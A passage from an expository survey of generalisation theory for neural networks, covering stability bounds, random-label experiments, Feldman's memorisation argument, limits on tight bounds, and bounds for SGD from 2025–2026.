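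The argument applies to any procedure that fits whatever labels it receives, not only SGD. Such a procedure has zero training error on random labels and a test error of 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of classes, so its uniform stability is at least 0.9 with ten classes and 0.999 with a thousand. Switching to cross-entropy loss does not help. Cross-entropy is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 on every misclassified example, so with ten classes, a network that fits random labels almost perfectly has a gap of at least about 0.62 between test and training cross-entropy.

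Uniform stability can be restricted to correctly labelled images, on the grounds that mislabelled ones never occur. The definition permits this, and the random-label experiment then does not apply. But the restriction would not tighten the bounds from the known proofs. Those bounds depend only on L, β, the step sizes, n and T, and L and β hardly depend on the labels because they are worst cases over all parameters.

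A better reply is that stability bounds depend on training time, so a run that stops once it has learned the true labels might still be stable if random labels take much longer to fit. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that random labels increased the training time only by "a small constant factor". If that factor is three, a bound that grows at most in proportion to T, and is at least 0.9 when the network has fitted the random labels, is still at least 0.3 at a third of that time. This is twice Inception's true gap. The reply does work for very short runs, because the training loss on random labels takes a while to start falling. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues accordingly describe the non-convex analysis of Hardt and colleagues as allowing very few passes over the data.

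Regularisation did not restore stability on ImageNet, although weight decay and dropout improve the bounds of Hardt and colleagues. With both, a larger Inception network still reached 91% training accuracy on random ImageNet labels, with 0.09% test accuracy. Without them, its training accuracy was 95%. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels, so a penalty can sometimes prevent memorisation. But for Inception on the true labels, weight decay raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%, so it cannot be the main reason that network generalises.

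Hardt and Recht conclude in their textbook that uniform stability cannot explain how large deep models generalise, but that a weaker, data-dependent notion might. On-average stability equals the expected generalisation gap, so it distinguishes networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels whenever their gaps differ. However, it is difficult to bound without first measuring the test error.

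### Networks that need to remember rare examples

Random labels are artificial, but Feldman (2020) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on realistic data, too, a learner must be unstable on some examples to do well. He measures how strongly a learner memorises training example i by the probability that it labels the example correctly after training on the full training set S, minus the same probability after training on S without example i.

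The average of this difference over the examples and over random samples equals the training accuracy with n examples minus the test accuracy with n − 1. This is the leave-one-out version of the swap identity. Average memorisation for the small Inception network is therefore about 0.14 on the true labels and 0.9 on random ones.

Feldman's argument starts from the observation that natural data have a long tail of rare types, such as a bird photographed from an unusual angle. Suppose that 20% of all data come from rare types, each with frequency 1/n, and that a learner can only label a rare type correctly if it has seen an example of it. About 37% of these types do not occur in the sample, and another 37% occur exactly once. Compare three learners that make no mistakes on common types:

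| Learner | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every example | 0 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Fits rare types only if they occur at least twice | 7.4% | 14.7% | 7.4% |
| Ignores rare types | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The learner that ignores rare types is the only stable one, and it has the highest test error. The learner that fits every example has a uniform stability of 1 in classification error, because removing the only example of a rare type makes its prediction for that type wrong. A learner with uniform stability 0.01 can correctly label a type it has seen once at most one percentage point more often than a type it has never seen, so it must mislabel almost all types it has seen only once.

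The result depends on how rare the types are. If each had frequency 1/(100n) instead, fitting every example would reduce the test error only from 20% to 19.8%, because a type that occurs once in the sample would rarely appear again. A learner cannot tell from a single odd example whether it belongs to a type that will recur or is an outlier. In Feldman's model, the best strategy is to fit both, since fitting an outlier does not increase the test error. The model does not include the possibility that fitting one example worsens predictions on others, which can happen in a network.

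In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated how much a network's accuracy on a training example depends on having trained on it, using MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Retraining a network once for every example would take far too much computation. Instead, they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the accuracy on an example between the networks that had trained on it and those that had not. The same networks therefore provide estimates for every example. These estimates describe sensitivity at 70% of the sample size, which is probably somewhat higher than with the full data.

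About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had a memorisation estimate of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. Memorised examples were thus more useful than average, whereas one would expect them to be less useful if they were mostly noise or labelling errors. But the 0.8-point difference is modest, and it does not distinguish examples that are useful because they are rare from those useful because they are hard.

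### Which algorithms have tight bounds

Both arguments concern uniform stability. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, by Gastpar, Nachum, Shafer and Weinberger, asks which algorithms have any tight generalisation bound, whatever quantity the bound uses. It calls an algorithm estimable if some function of the training sample, which may depend on the algorithm, is close to the population risk with high probability for every distribution in a class. A tight bound provides such an estimate, and adding the margin of error to an estimate gives a tight bound. This definition covers stability bounds because they depend on the algorithm.

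Their results are easiest to see when the training set is about as large as learning requires. Suppose a hidden rule assigns one of two labels to every input, and the rule is one of about 2ⁿ candidates, any two of which agree on about half of all inputs. Each training example rules out about half of the remaining false candidates, so after n examples about one is left on average, alongside the true rule. A learner that picks a candidate consistent with the sample then has a test error of either 0 or about 1/2, and the sample gives no way to tell which. Any estimate of the test error from the sample is therefore off by at least about 1/4 in one of the two cases.

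Gastpar and colleagues prove in their NeurIPS paper that, in this situation, every estimate is off by nearly 1/4 or more with probability at least 0.16. The 2023 paper gives a similar trade-off for parity functions, where the label indicates whether the number of ones in a hidden set of input bits is odd. If an algorithm learns a suitable part of this class, no estimate for it can have an error below 1/4. With 11 labels instead of two, a wrong rule has an error of 10/11, and the limit rises to 0.45.

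Zero is an accurate estimate of the test error when there are far fewer than 2ⁿ candidates, because usually only the true rule fits the training data. When there are far more, the learner nearly always fails, and 1/2 is accurate. The test error is therefore hard to estimate when success depends on luck. The algorithm is also unstable then, because replacing one example can change which rules fit the data and turn a test error of 0 into 1/2. Gastpar and colleagues relate the existence of a tight bound to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss, which is (1/4)² = 1/16 in the example with one false rule.

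Their positive result, that sufficiently stable algorithms have tight bounds, assumes that removing a batch of examples hardly changes the loss. A model trained without 1,000 of the examples can be tested on them with a standard error of at most 0.016, and by stability the model trained on all the data has nearly the same loss. This stability is a property of the algorithm together with a family of distributions, so random labels matter only if the family contains them. Because the estimate essentially comes from a validation set, the theorem guarantees that one can measure the gap accurately, but not that a formula in L, β, η and T predicts it.

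How far the negative results apply to real networks is less clear. One theorem in the NeurIPS paper uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d of a model class, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It gives a family of distributions on which certain interpolating learners have no estimate of generalisation error accurate to within 1/4, but it requires the number of training examples n to be at most √d/10. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, d would have to be at least 2.5 · 10¹¹, far more than a network with a few million parameters can have. A theorem in the 2023 paper needs only n ≤ d/2, but it concerns bounds that ignore the algorithm, so it does not cover stability bounds. It shows that such algorithm-independent bounds fail for at least 49% of combinations of algorithm and distribution. The paper lists the range between √d and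 d as an open question.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that, without some assumption about the data, theory can rule out overfitting by restricting the model class, or underfitting by allowing a universal one, but not both. They also write that, after much investigation, it "remains unclear" whether explanations based on small model classes apply to practical networks.

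### Bounds for networks from 2025 and 2026

Recent work relies on structure that real networks have. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* uses the fact that in many ReLU networks, multiplying all the weights by a positive c multiplies the output by c^H, where H is the number of layers without weight normalisation. With two classes, the prediction is the sign of the output, so it depends only on the direction of the weight vector. The paper therefore measures the loss at w/‖w‖.

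A step of size η at w changes the direction of w as much as a step of size η‖w‖^(H−2) on the unit sphere. The paper uses the loss max{0, −y · output}, which SGD can reduce by shrinking the weights. With noisy labels and suitable step sizes, ‖w‖ decreases like 1/√t. For H = 3, steps that decay like 1/√t then act on the direction like steps of order 1/t, as the theorem of Hardt and colleagues requires. For H = 4, even constant steps act like steps of order 1/t. In the paper's experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, steps of order 1/√t trained faster than steps of order 1/t and gave better test accuracy.

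The resulting bound on the gap has the familiar form T^(a/(1+a))/n, times a constant. The exponent contains

a = (4c/m) · (M + β/H),

where m is the lowest population loss on the sphere, M is the largest loss on any example there, and c is at least 1. Since M is at least m, a is greater than 4. Ignoring constants, the bound is then vacuous once T reaches n^1.25 at the latest, which for CIFAR-10 is about 15 passes. The paper's own example, a loss with two parameters and H = 3, has M = 2.8, m = 1 and β = 17, so a is about 34 when c = 1. With n = 50,000, the full formula gives 0.88 after one pass and exceeds 1.83, the whole range of that loss, during the third.

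The theorem assumes that the training loss on the sphere stays above m/2 throughout training. This excludes many of the most interesting networks, since a network with 100% training accuracy has a training loss of zero there. The paper shows that some condition like this is unavoidable with noisy labels, because a training loss below m/2 implies a generalisation gap of at least m/2. The experiments in the main text compare training curves and do not evaluate the bound, so they do not show that it is non-vacuous for a real network.

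*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) bounds the largest generalisation gap among all the parameter vectors an optimiser produces, using a stability parameter and a measure of the set's complexity. Its experiments examine how tight the bounds are in practical settings. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) does not use stability. Its proof adds virtual noise, which exists only in the analysis, to SGD's path to limit how much the weights reveal about the data. This noise can now adapt to the earlier part of the run, which adds a term to the bound for the mismatch between the adaptive noise and a reference. The numerical section illustrates proxies for the terms in the bound, so it does not establish a non-vacuous guarantee for a trained network.

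Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start from the swap identity and approximate the gap instead of bounding it. Let vᵢ be the change in the parameters when a fresh example replaces example i. If SGD ends where the gradient of the training loss is almost zero, they argue, then

gap ≈ ½ · average of vᵢᵀ (∇²R_S) vᵢ,

where ∇²R_S is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Sensitivity thus matters only in directions where the loss curves. Lan and colleagues interpret the variation between SGD's mini-batch gradients as a bootstrap, an estimate of sampling variability obtained by resampling the data one has. Since SGD tends to avoid regions where this variation is large, it would also reduce the sensitivity.

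The approximation fails on the opening averaging example with values of ±1, even though SGD returns the sample average, where the gradient of the training loss is exactly zero. Replacing an example changes the average by (z′ − z)/n, so the formula gives a gap of 1/n², but the true gap is 1/n, a hundred times larger at n = 100. The proof treats the gradient on the replaced example as if it were as small as the average gradient over the sample, but at the sample average the individual gradients are large and cancel. The approximation is more plausible for networks that fit every training example closely, since their individual gradients are small too.

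Lan and colleagues test the idea by penalising the difference between mini-batch and full gradients. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, a simplified form of this penalty gave a convolutional network a lower test loss than weight decay alone, but training took about 2.2 times as long. At larger step sizes, a strong penalty sometimes increased the test loss. The experiment supports using gradient variation to guide training, but it does not compare the bound's value with the network's actual generalisation gap.
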